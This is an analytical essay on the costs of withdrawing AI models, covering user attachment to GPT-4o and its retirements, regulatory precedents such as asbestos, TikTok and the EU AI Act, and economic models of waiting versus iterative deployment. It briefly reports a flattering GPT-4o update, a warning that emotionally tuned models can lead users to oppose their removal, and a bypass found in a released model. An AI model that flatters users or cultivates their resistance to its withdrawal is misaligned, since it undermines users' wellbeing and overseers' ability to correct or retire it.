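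Similar concerns have led to lawsuits against Character.ai, another company that offers AI companions. Families have alleged that conversations with its chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and to severe distress. In October 2025 Character.ai banned everyone under 18. The ban shows that a company will sometimes take a companion away from users who are attached to it when keeping it available could be costly in court, though it does not show that the allegations are true.

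In the earlier invented example (B = 100, H = 130, S = 15, L = 10, with a tenth of the harm surviving withdrawal), never releasing the model gained 30 and withdrawing it lost 8. Now suppose the developer makes the model warmer, which raises H to 150 and L to 40. Never releasing it would gain 50, but withdrawing it would lose 20 (0.9 × 150 − 100 − 15 − 40), so the change makes the model both more harmful and harder to justify removing.

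Someone who leaves L out because they think it is a bias gets the opposite answer, a gain of 20 from withdrawal. For most AI tools L is small, so the dispute over it makes little difference, but for a companion it can determine whether withdrawal does more good than harm. Grief over a companion also seems hard to justify leaving out, since few people would tell a widow that her loss doesn't count because she would have been fine had she never married. It is harder to decide how much weight to give the preferences of users whom the model may have influenced. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A user whom a chatbot has persuaded of something false is unlikely to ask for its withdrawal. But most of those who defended GPT-4o may not have been harmed by it, and some say it helped them through the worst periods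 of their lives.

Naito expects attachment to narrow the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model without resistance from users. The posts in the study show only that people were upset, so they do not test this. OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence, because for six months it kept offering a model that, by its own account, caused more unhealthy reliance than the default. But OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement in its January notice, and it presumably would not have brought GPT-4o back if it had considered the model seriously dangerous.

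Rerouting was a compromise that left GPT-4o in place for ordinary chats and replaced it where a mistake could be most serious. If Keeman and Keeman are right about how often GPT-4o missed a crisis, rerouting targeted the right conversations. But attached users cared most about those same conversations, so rerouting could not spare users who had done nothing wrong, as a narrower restriction normally does.

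### The update that nobody had time to love

OpenAI had already removed one version of GPT-4o without this trouble. It released a flattering update on April 25, 2025, and reversed it on April 29. The case for removal was stronger because the flattery was more extreme than anything users later defended. Removal was also easier because the update had been out for only four days. Users got back the version they had been talking to the week before, so any attachment they had was probably to that version.

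OpenAI acted just as fast in June 2025, when it reversed an update to o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. These cases are consistent with L growing over time, but also with the simpler explanation that returning to a familiar version is easy no matter how long the newer one has been out. Fable 5 doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it was on sale for three days and its users also had a familiar model to return to.

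The April rollback removed only GPT-4o's excess warmth. Users defended the warmth that remained in August, after three more months with it. A developer that corrects only the most obvious form of a fault may later find that users have come to regard the milder form as the model's personality.

### Why the second retirement held

| Withdrawal from ChatGPT | Time since release | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
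| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 4 days | None | Held |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | None | Reversed within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Held |
| GPT-5.6, December 2026 | About 5 months | About a month | Due on 23 December |

The second removal of GPT-4o was no harder than the first, which suggests that attachment doesn't simply grow with time and decide the outcome. OpenAI's explanation is that subscribers had asked for more time to move their work and for a model with GPT-4o's conversational style. By January they had had almost six months, and OpenAI had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. That may have been enough for users who had wanted a pleasant manner or had only needed to rebuild their prompts.

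The status quo had changed as well. In August 2025, nearly everyone who opened ChatGPT got GPT-4o. By February it was an option subscribers had to select, and people who had joined since August might never have tried it. Users' preference for the existing option, which had hurt OpenAI in the summer, now helped it. Taking the model away from everybody overnight had given far more people a grievance than taking it from the few who still sought it out.

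The people still using GPT-4o in February were probably the most attached to it, so the loss per person may well have been greater than before. But fewer people felt it, so fewer subscriptions were at risk. A company can therefore wait for opposition to shrink without doing anything for the people who will suffer most. Advance notice may also have reduced opposition. In August 2025 some 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, whose shutdown Anthropic had announced about two months earlier, and Anthropic did not bring the model back.

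OpenAI may also have been more determined the second time, after seeing how the model affected some users and how the protest disrupted its plans. It retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o but discussed only GPT-4o at length in its announcement, so it clearly expected resistance. All these things changed between August and February, and two removals are too few to show which mattered most.

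GPT-4o's shutdown in the API seems to bother far fewer people. OpenAI announced it on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. A complaint about the short notice on OpenAI's developer forum had about 200 views and no replies by late November. A thread about the retirement of an image model that gave one developer's game its look had 21 replies. Developers who use GPT-4o through the API probably care more about whether the next model works than about its personality. However, the protesters on X may not read that forum, so it may not reflect their views on the API shutdown.

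GPT-5.6 is drawing a similar reaction, even though most people have had it for only about five months. OpenAI plans to retire it from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and has made GPT-6.2 Sol the default (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). Users are protesting on X about losing a favourite. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model's fans consider GPT-6.2 inferior and call the change "painful".

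GPT-5.6 Sol is also a rare case of a model being first withheld and then withdrawn. In June, when only government-approved customers could use it, most people were waiting for an upgrade, whereas in November they were losing a model they knew. The November complaints sound more personal, but without a count from both occasions the comparison is only suggestive. If GPT-4o's retirement in February held because users had notice and an established default, this one should hold too. If OpenAI backs down, its firmness over GPT-4o may have had more to do with worries about that particular model.

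## Do regulators find it harder to remove a product than to keep it off the market?

Regulators often find removal harder, and in many fields the law makes it so. A company usually has to show that a new drug is safe, whereas an agency that wants an old chemical off the market has to show that it is dangerous. AI law is different because companies can release most models without approval. In the experiments on investments and office rents, individuals favoured whatever was already in place. Officials may share that bias, but four other mechanisms would slow removals even without it.

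### Who has to prove it

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes two ways US agencies regulate risk. Under screening, a company needs permission before it can sell a product, as with new food additives. Under standard setting, companies carry on as usual until an agency orders a change, as with most workplace hazards. Congress generally chose screening for new products and standard setting for old ones.

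This matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a product is. A screening agency can refuse the product because the applicant hasn't proved it safe, but a standard-setting agency that knows just as little will lose in court. If the evidence puts the chance that an additive causes cancer at 30%, an agency that demands near-certainty of safety will keep it off the market, but one that must show harm is more likely than not can't remove it.

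Screening also makes the applicant pay for the tests and lose sales while it waits. When an agency sets a standard, delay benefits the companies it regulates, since they can go on selling until the agency finishes. Laws on old products also usually limit how much an agency can make an industry spend. Huber cites a 1981 Supreme Court ruling on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The court accepted a dust limit that, by the government's estimate, would still leave 15% of them with the disease, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

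### Whose losses people notice

Huber attributes the double standard mainly to how legislators perceive the burdens of regulation. If they remove a product, factories have to pay for changes and customers complain, but if they keep a new one out, the people who would have benefited rarely know it. He doubts the rival explanation that agencies understand old risks better, because experts still lacked information about hazards as familiar as asbestos and wood fires.

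The people an existing product harms can also be hard to identify. When a ban closes a chemical plant, its workers know they have lost their jobs. If the plant stays open, some of its neighbours may get cancer, but nobody can say in advance which ones. Legislators who respond to the people who contact them will therefore hear more from those who want to keep the product.

Huber was arguing for less screening, and his essay offers examples rather than measurements. It shows that the laws of the time treated old and new products differently, but his explanation for the difference is only a plausible guess.

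### An industry that can fight back

A product on the market also earns money that its industry can use to defend it. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need to see a technology in use before they know how to regulate it, and an industry that gains political power as the technology spreads. The industry may be too powerful to regulate by the time policymakers know how. Its power depends on how many voters it can influence and where they live, how much money it has, and how sympathetic the public is.

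Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. AI companies also have money to spend. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) reports that eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though firms like Microsoft and Meta lobby on many issues besides AI.

The AI industry's growth also creates opponents. Groups that want stricter AI rules have raised money too, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the industry's new campaign fund had misjudged its first attack, on a New York legislator running for Congress. If the public turns against AI, a larger industry may have less political support despite having more money.

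Callander's short chapter has no data on AI, so its argument is a prediction that others could test. It is also about the growth of an industry, not the release of one model. Anthropic and OpenAI can lobby just as hard while holding a model back as after releasing it. The argument is therefore a strong reason to pass laws early, but a weaker reason to expect that recalling a particular model will be harder than stopping its release.

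### Rules that leave old products alone

Legislators often avoid disputes over removing products by exempting those already on sale. In a 1983 law review article, Huber called this pattern the "old-new division" and found it in American rules on pesticides, air and water pollution, food ingredients and toxic chemicals.

An exemption makes a law easier to pass, because the companies best able to oppose it have little to lose. It gives those companies an advantage over newcomers, who have to meet the stricter rule. A factory owner may keep an old plant running longer than planned because a replacement would count as new. The exemption can therefore prolong the risk that led to the law.

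### Asbestos

Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre that causes several cancers, was in wide use when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to review new chemicals before they went on sale, but tens of thousands of existing ones stayed on the market without safety tests. To ban an existing chemical, the EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk".

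The EPA announced in 1979 that it might regulate asbestos under the Act, and ten years later it banned almost all uses in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and to cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban.

Judge Smith's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) held that the EPA bears "a heavier burden" when it bans a chemical than when it merely regulates one. The EPA had compared a complete ban on asbestos with no further action, but had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. It had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes. The EPA estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives over 13 years and cost at least $128 million. Making PVC pipe, the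 likely replacement, exposes workers to another carcinogen.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the Fifth Circuit did uphold the EPA's ban on asbestos products that had already left the American market, and its power to ban uses that nobody had yet invented. A month later, the court clarified that the first holding covered only products that nobody was making, importing or processing on 12 July 1989, the day the EPA issued its rule. The agency, the mineral and the evidence of harm were the same throughout, and the ban survived where no business depended on the product.

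This is unusually direct evidence that removal is harder than exclusion, but it isn't evidence of bias, because banning something nobody makes does cost less. The judges' discussion of car brakes shows the same difference. They thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars looked reasonable, because manufacturers were already designing cars to work without them. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about whether substitutes would be safe in them. A ban on replacement brakes might have caused more deaths on the road than it prevented from cancer.

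The EPA may have been able to meet the legal burden. Rothschild used the agency's archives to argue that it could have justified the asbestos ban if it had quantified more of the benefits, and that disputes with the White House budget office had weakened its case. About 70 other countries have banned asbestos after their industries and builders had used it, so widespread use does not by itself prevent removal.

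The defeat discouraged the EPA from trying again to ban an existing chemical under the Act until after Congress amended it in 2016. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the United States, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years. The Trump administration announced a review of that ban in 2025 but dropped the plan about three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*.

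On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the new asbestos ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, found that none of the challengers had properly shown that the ban harmed them, so he did not consider whether it was justified. The chemical industry's associations had not identified the members the ban would harm. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that a union that wanted stricter rules also lost, partly because it had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one.

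So 47 years after the EPA's first announcement, inertia favored the ban instead of continued asbestos use, because once a removal is in force, the people who want the product back have to make the case. This advantage does not always save a rule. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September the same court had struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride.

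### TikTok

The attempt to remove TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, failed at a later stage. President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell its American business in 2020. A court blocked a related order before it took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, and TikTok briefly went offline on 19 January, the deadline for a sale.

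The next day Trump, who had just returned to office, suspended enforcement for 75 days, and he extended the suspension several times while his officials negotiated. The Department of Justice told Apple, whose app store carries TikTok, in a letter that Apple had not violated the law. ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept nearly 20% of the American business and licenses its algorithm to the new owners.

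The law changed who controls the app, which was its main purpose, and users kept what they had. But the threatened ban lasted no more than a few hours or days, even though Congress and the Supreme Court had both acted. When a product needs approval first, an official can keep it off the market by doing nothing. Removing a product takes a series of decisions, and any later official can stop the removal by refusing to carry out the next one.

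It is harder to say how much the app's users influenced Trump. TikTok's American company claims 200 million users and 7.5 million businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025) describes a survey of 5,123 adults in which 12% of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users. Among opponents of the ban, 57% of users and 31% of non-users said a major reason was the harm to people who relied on the app for income.

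These figures suggest that people defend what they use, although people who trust TikTok are also more likely to use it in the first place. The most common objection, cited by about three-quarters of opponents in both groups, was free speech, which has nothing to do with habit. Support for a ban also fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% two years later, with declines among both users and non-users. TikTok was already well established in 2023, so its presence on people's phones cannot explain the change. Trump also had an ordinary reason to wait, because a sale would meet the government's security concerns with less disruption to users than a ban.

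### Existing models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, has an old-new division of its own. Article 111 sets different terms for AI that was on the market before certain dates. In the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024, the terms are:

| Type of AI | On the market before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
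| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Comply only if the design changes significantly |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Comply by the end of 2030 |

High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. A bank that installed such a system before the cut-off date can use it indefinitely if the design stays the same, while a competitor that buys a similar one later needs a version that meets the full rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would start the high-risk rules as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Under the proposal, the cut-off for exemption moves with the starting date, so each month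 of delay adds systems that may never have to meet the rules.

The exemption could encourage a bank to leave old software alone when an update would make it safer. But AI changes faster than chemicals or power stations. Companies that build on a hosted model often have to switch when the provider retires it, and the new model may count as a significant change. Asbestos pipe can stay in the ground for decades, whereas few AI products from 2026 are likely to survive unchanged into the 2030s.

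For general-purpose models, the exemption is only temporary and may make little difference. OpenAI released GPT-4o before the cut-off, so it has until August 2027 to make the model comply, but it plans to shut down the last versions in January. It released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off and got no extra time. The Act's outright bans, which cover practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, have no exemption and have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025. This shows that legislators will regulate existing products when they consider the harm serious enough.

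### Who can order a model off the market?

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to justify its request, usually after evaluating the model.

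However, the provider doesn't need a licence to release the model. The regulator therefore bears the burden of proof from the start, whereas with drugs it takes on that burden only on release. Legally, the Commission may even find it easier to remove a dangerous model than to keep it off the market, since it has more to examine after release. But it might not use that power against a model with hundreds of millions of users.

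The United States has no close equivalent to Article 93. The order that took Fable 5 offline relied on export controls, which may not have authorized it. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can make a company delete models built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. That power depends on how the company got the data, so it would not cover a model merely because it is dangerous. The TikTok law lets the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, so it might apply to a popular Chinese chatbot but not an American one.

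In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and AI with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Reason magazine objected that the bill would apply to systems already in use (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

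If that reading is right, the bill would make it illegal for a company to keep selling a product that was legal when it launched, and would take tools away from people who had done nothing wrong. Those are good reasons for a transition period but weaker ones for a permanent exemption, because a trait that is dangerous in next year's model is also dangerous in this year's. An exemption would also reward companies for releasing systems with that trait before the law took effect.

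Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would affect work inside laboratories more than products the public uses, so fewer customers would have a reason to fight it. He may also consider such AI the most urgent danger.

### Fast removals and slow approvals

Governments can act quickly after a product's release. Italy blocked ChatGPT within months of its launch, and Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of a written order. In both cases officials used powers that let them act before making their full case, whereas the EPA had to complete its case before the asbestos ban could take effect. Rules about evidence and procedure seem to explain the speed of a removal better than the number of users does. Governments can also act quickly in a product's favour, as when Trump suspended the TikTok ban in a day.

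A preference for the status quo can also keep good products off the market. When a law requires approval only for new products, people go on using the old ones, which may be worse. Huber's examples include the sweeteners saccharin and aspartame. Congress passed a special act to keep saccharin legal despite its suspected risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took ten years to approve aspartame, and could not approve it merely because it was safer than saccharin. Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamates, a third sweetener, while the United States did the reverse, so at least one of the two countries banned the safer product.

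The cost of testing can keep a useful product off the market even if it would pass every test. If a pesticide needs $20 million of tests and would earn its maker only $19 million, the maker will never apply for approval. Huber proposed that a single agency should compare a new product with the old ones it would replace. His proposal doesn't depend on his overstated claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than old ones, since a fair comparison would also identify new products that are less safe.

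The proposal applies fairly directly to AI. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-5-mini detected users in crisis more reliably than GPT-4o, though it was worse at withholding harmful advice. An agency that required approval only for new models could have kept people in crisis talking to GPT-4o, which was more likely to miss the signs.

### When old products deserve different treatment

A regulator can treat an old product more leniently than an identical new one without being biased. In the earlier invented example, a model brought benefits of 100, withdrawal left users 25 worse off through switching costs and felt losses, and a tenth of the harm continued after withdrawal. A regulator seeking the best overall result would keep the model off the market if its expected harm was above 100. Once the model was released, the regulator would withdraw it only if the expected harm was above about 139,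 because withdrawal would prevent nine-tenths of the harm but lose the 100 in benefits and add the 25 in switching costs and felt losses (125 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 139).

If the harm is 120, the regulator should refuse the new model and leave the existing one on sale. It would be hard to defend keeping an existing model on sale at a harm of 200 or refusing a new one at 60. Either decision would more likely reflect bias or political pressure. Someone who thinks that felt losses should not count would withdraw the existing model once the harm reached about 128.

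Real regulators can't measure harm this precisely, but they can ask who a removal would hurt and why. The driver of an older car in 1991 had bought it when asbestos brakes were normal and could not redesign the brake system. Neither was true of a manufacturer that wanted to put the same brakes in a new car. Concern for people who relied on the old rules therefore justifies letting them keep what they have, or giving them time and help to replace it, but not the unlimited new sales that the 1976 Act allowed for thousands of untested chemicals.

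Reliance also counts for less when people knew a change was coming. A business that bought recruitment software in 2022 could not have known what the AI Act would require, but one that bought the same software in July 2026 had two years' warning.

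## When is it better to wait, and when to release and learn?

The regulator in that example knew how much harm the model would do, but usually nobody knows this when a developer releases a model. Waiting may reveal a harm before anyone depends on the model, but some harms appear only once people use it. The better choice depends mainly on how people learn about the harm and how much they would lose if the model were withdrawn.

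### What waiting is worth

Suppose that using a model is worth 10 in each of two periods, but with probability 0.3 it turns out to be harmful, and using it in the second period is then worth −40 instead. Suppose also that the developer cannot undo a release. Releasing the model now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 5 on average. Waiting seems to be worth nothing, because a developer that had learned nothing by the second period would expect to lose 5 by releasing then, and so would never release.

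But if research during the first period will show whether the model is harmful, the developer can wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which makes it the better choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. Economists call the extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In this example it is 7, the difference between waiting with research and waiting without it.

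Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that anyone who ignores the chance to learn will undervalue waiting. They also stress that waiting is not always better. If the first period's use were worth 13 instead of 10, releasing immediately would be worth 8, which is more than waiting would be worth even with the research.

The argument depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model without loss as soon as it learned of the harm, releasing now would be worth 17. The ability to withdraw a model with little loss is also an option, and a developer can keep that option while people use the model.

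In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why that option tends to disappear. Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and favouring choices that people can correct later.

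Nuclear power shows how an early choice of technology can become hard to reverse. According to Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, private companies followed, and the other designs fell behind. Gans also mentions leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, which governments eventually replaced after decades of use.

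*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of experience and finds the dilemma real but less disabling than Collingridge's wording suggests. Regulators have done well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. They have had more trouble with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI presents both difficulties. A hosted model at least has a single operator, as a reactor does, whereas an open-weight model may have thousands.

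### Learning from use

Arrow and Fisher's decision-maker learns just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development provides the information. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. If only use can show whether a model is harmful, a developer that waits learns nothing, and waiting in the example is again worth 0.

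Even then, the developer may not need a full release. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development it takes to get the information, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected AI to arrive in one sudden leap. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because experience with each system helps make the next one safe and releases give society time to adapt.

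OpenAI has some evidence that using a model reveals problems its developers did not foresee. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use it again.

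This second case supports a small trial more than a public release. Few people had access, so a pause caused little disruption. OpenAI says that testing requires close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that because AI is improving exponentially, a company that acts only once it can see the effects will act too late. He also warns that precautions that worked for one model may fail for the next, in which case experience with the first is a poor guide. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, has argued that OpenAI was right to be careful with that model and that its caution was fully consistent with iterative deployment.

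OpenAI partly concedes the point, accepting that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits. It says it might then test the model in secure settings or limit it to trusted users. The two sides therefore agree that some models should not go straight to the public, but disagree about how soon those models will arrive and whether anyone will recognise them in time. Iterative deployment is a good way to find mistakes that a company can survive and correct, but it does not help with a mistake that does most of its damage the first time.

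### Two models of how fast to adopt

Economists have put both arguments into mathematical form. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology eventually turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and some sectors that use it will be unable to return to the old one. Their example is schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm pupils' education.

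The estimate of μ, the probability of a disaster, falls with each year that passes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

Let O and N be what a sector produces with the old and new technology, *g* and *G* the rates at which these grow, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. Let λ be the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, η the chance that the sector cannot go back, and *m* the damage as a multiple of N. If *m* is at least 1, the sector should adopt the new technology when

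N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − *g*) + (*m* − 1)N/(ρ − *G*)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up for good plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output. Sectors where less can go wrong should therefore adopt first. The others follow as μ falls and N's lead grows, slowly at first and then faster.

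One surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. This is because the potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes that the chance of a disaster is 20%, that half of the sectors using the new technology could not go back to the old one, and that the damage is one to five times output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The illustration also assumes that both technologies start out equally good. Early adopters therefore gain almost nothing, and the formula delays adoption in every sector for about 18 years in the first case and 9 in the second. A technology that is already much better than the old one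 would justify an earlier start, so these figures are not a sensible timetable for AI.

In this model, companies left alone adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax use of the technology, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes the assumption about learning by making it depend on use. In Gans's 2024 draft, an imaginary planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period and, with probability μ, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm during the first period is proportional to use, so full use is certain to reveal it, a tenth of full use has a one in ten chance, and no use reveals nothing.

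If the planner can reverse adoption at no cost and values both periods equally, full adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* in the first period and (1 − μ)*b* in the second, when the planner keeps only harmless AI. With *b* = 10, *d* = 50 and μ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 5 in the first period but to gain 7 in the second, and so adopts. Without learning, the planner would adopt only if μ were below 20%. Learning raises that limit to 2*b*/(*d* + *b*), or about 33%. (The draft's formula has a minus sign in place of this plus, which does not fit its own payoffs.)

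If the planner cannot reverse adoption, the prospect of learning more makes an optimist, who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere, hold back in case bad news comes. But it can lead a pessimist, who would otherwise have adopted none, to try some in the hope of good news. With the same *b* and *d*, Gans's payoffs imply that a planner who puts the chance of harm at 15% should start at about 71% of full adoption instead of 100%, and one who puts it at 21% should start at about 47% instead of zero.

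| How the planner learns | Effect on early adoption if reversible | Effect if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| Through tests or time | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

The two papers disagree mostly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept, though, that early use might teach society something or add to the risk. Gans replies that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials but less well when the harm depends on how people behave. For instance, a test may show that a chatbot makes homework harder to grade, but not how teaching will change over the following years.

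Both are right about different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, so a developer that releases the model to find out is taking an unnecessary risk. Fable 5 is a less clear case, because Amazon's researchers found their bypass only after the release. But they were also testing the model, which Anthropic could have invited them to do before the launch.

Lost skills and attachment are much harder to test for in advance, because they develop over months of ordinary use. They also create the worst form of Collingridge's dilemma, since users become dependent during the same months that a company needs to discover these harms. A company that wants to learn about them should therefore follow a small group of users for a long time, instead of giving everybody the model for a short time.

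### An example with a cost of withdrawal

In Gans's model, adoption is either free to reverse or impossible to reverse. Most real withdrawals fall in between. So we now assume the developer in the first example can withdraw the model at a cost C, the whole extra cost of withdrawal (S + L + kH).

After a full release, the developer gains 10 in the first period. In the second, it gains another 10 if the model is harmless and loses C by withdrawing it if it is harmful. The release is therefore worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3C, or 17 − 0.3C. Once C is above 40, keeping the harmful model does less damage than withdrawing it, so the release is worth 5 however high C goes. Waiting is worth 7 if tests reveal the harm and 0 if only using the model can reveal it.

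The developer can also run a trial with a tenth of the users, at a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the withdrawal cost. Suppose the trial reveals whether the model is harmful, and the developer then withdraws it if it is and releases it to everybody if it isn't. The trial is then worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1C, or 8 − 0.03C.

| Choice | C = 0 | C = 20 | C = 33⅓ | C = 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
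| Full release | 17 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Trial that reveals the harm | 8 | 7.4 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Waiting, if tests reveal the harm | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Waiting, if only use reveals the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only use reveals the harm, the trial beats full release once C is above about 33, because the developer gives up 9 in the first period by starting small but saves 0.27C in expected withdrawal costs (9 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 33). Waiting is never best in this case. If tests can reveal the harm, the developer should release fully when C is below 33 and wait when it is above.

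So a moderate cost of withdrawal doesn't justify holding a model back. Even at C = 20, twice the value of a whole period of use, full release is still much better than waiting. If the weights are published, C may well be above 40.

Some of the example's omissions favour full release, and the most important is harm in the first period. If a harmful model did damage *h* in that period under full release, and a tenth of *h* in a trial, full release would be the better choice only if *h* + C were below 33. If *h* were 50, the same as the damage in the second period before subtracting the benefit, the trial would be better even if withdrawal were free.

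The assumption that the trial always finds the harm is another simplification, and it favours the trial. In Gans's model, a trial with a tenth of the users would miss a harm nine times out of ten. The developer would then know too little to justify expanding, and the trial would be worth less than 1. The trial beats an irreversible full release only if it catches the harm at least 83% of the time.

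Whether a trial can reveal a harm depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 has a serious reaction and the developer hears about every case. A trial with a million people will almost certainly include at least one case, while a trial with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including one. A trial might never reveal a harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses the model, such as a change in how employers hire.

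The result also depends on the chance of harm. If that chance were below 25%, with the harm still at 40, full release would beat the trial at any C. But the trial can still be better when there is a small chance of a very large harm. With a 1% chance of losing 4,000, the trial is worth about 7, while a release that nobody can undo is worth about −20.

Unlike the developer in the example, real developers don't know the probabilities or the cost precisely in advance. C, which is fixed in the example, also usually rises the longer people use the model. An early warning is therefore worth more than it is in the example.

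*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) studies a similar choice for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay full adoption, since a company that installs today's system may be unable to benefit from later ones. The model includes profit but not harm to outsiders, so it cannot show how cautious a regulator should be.

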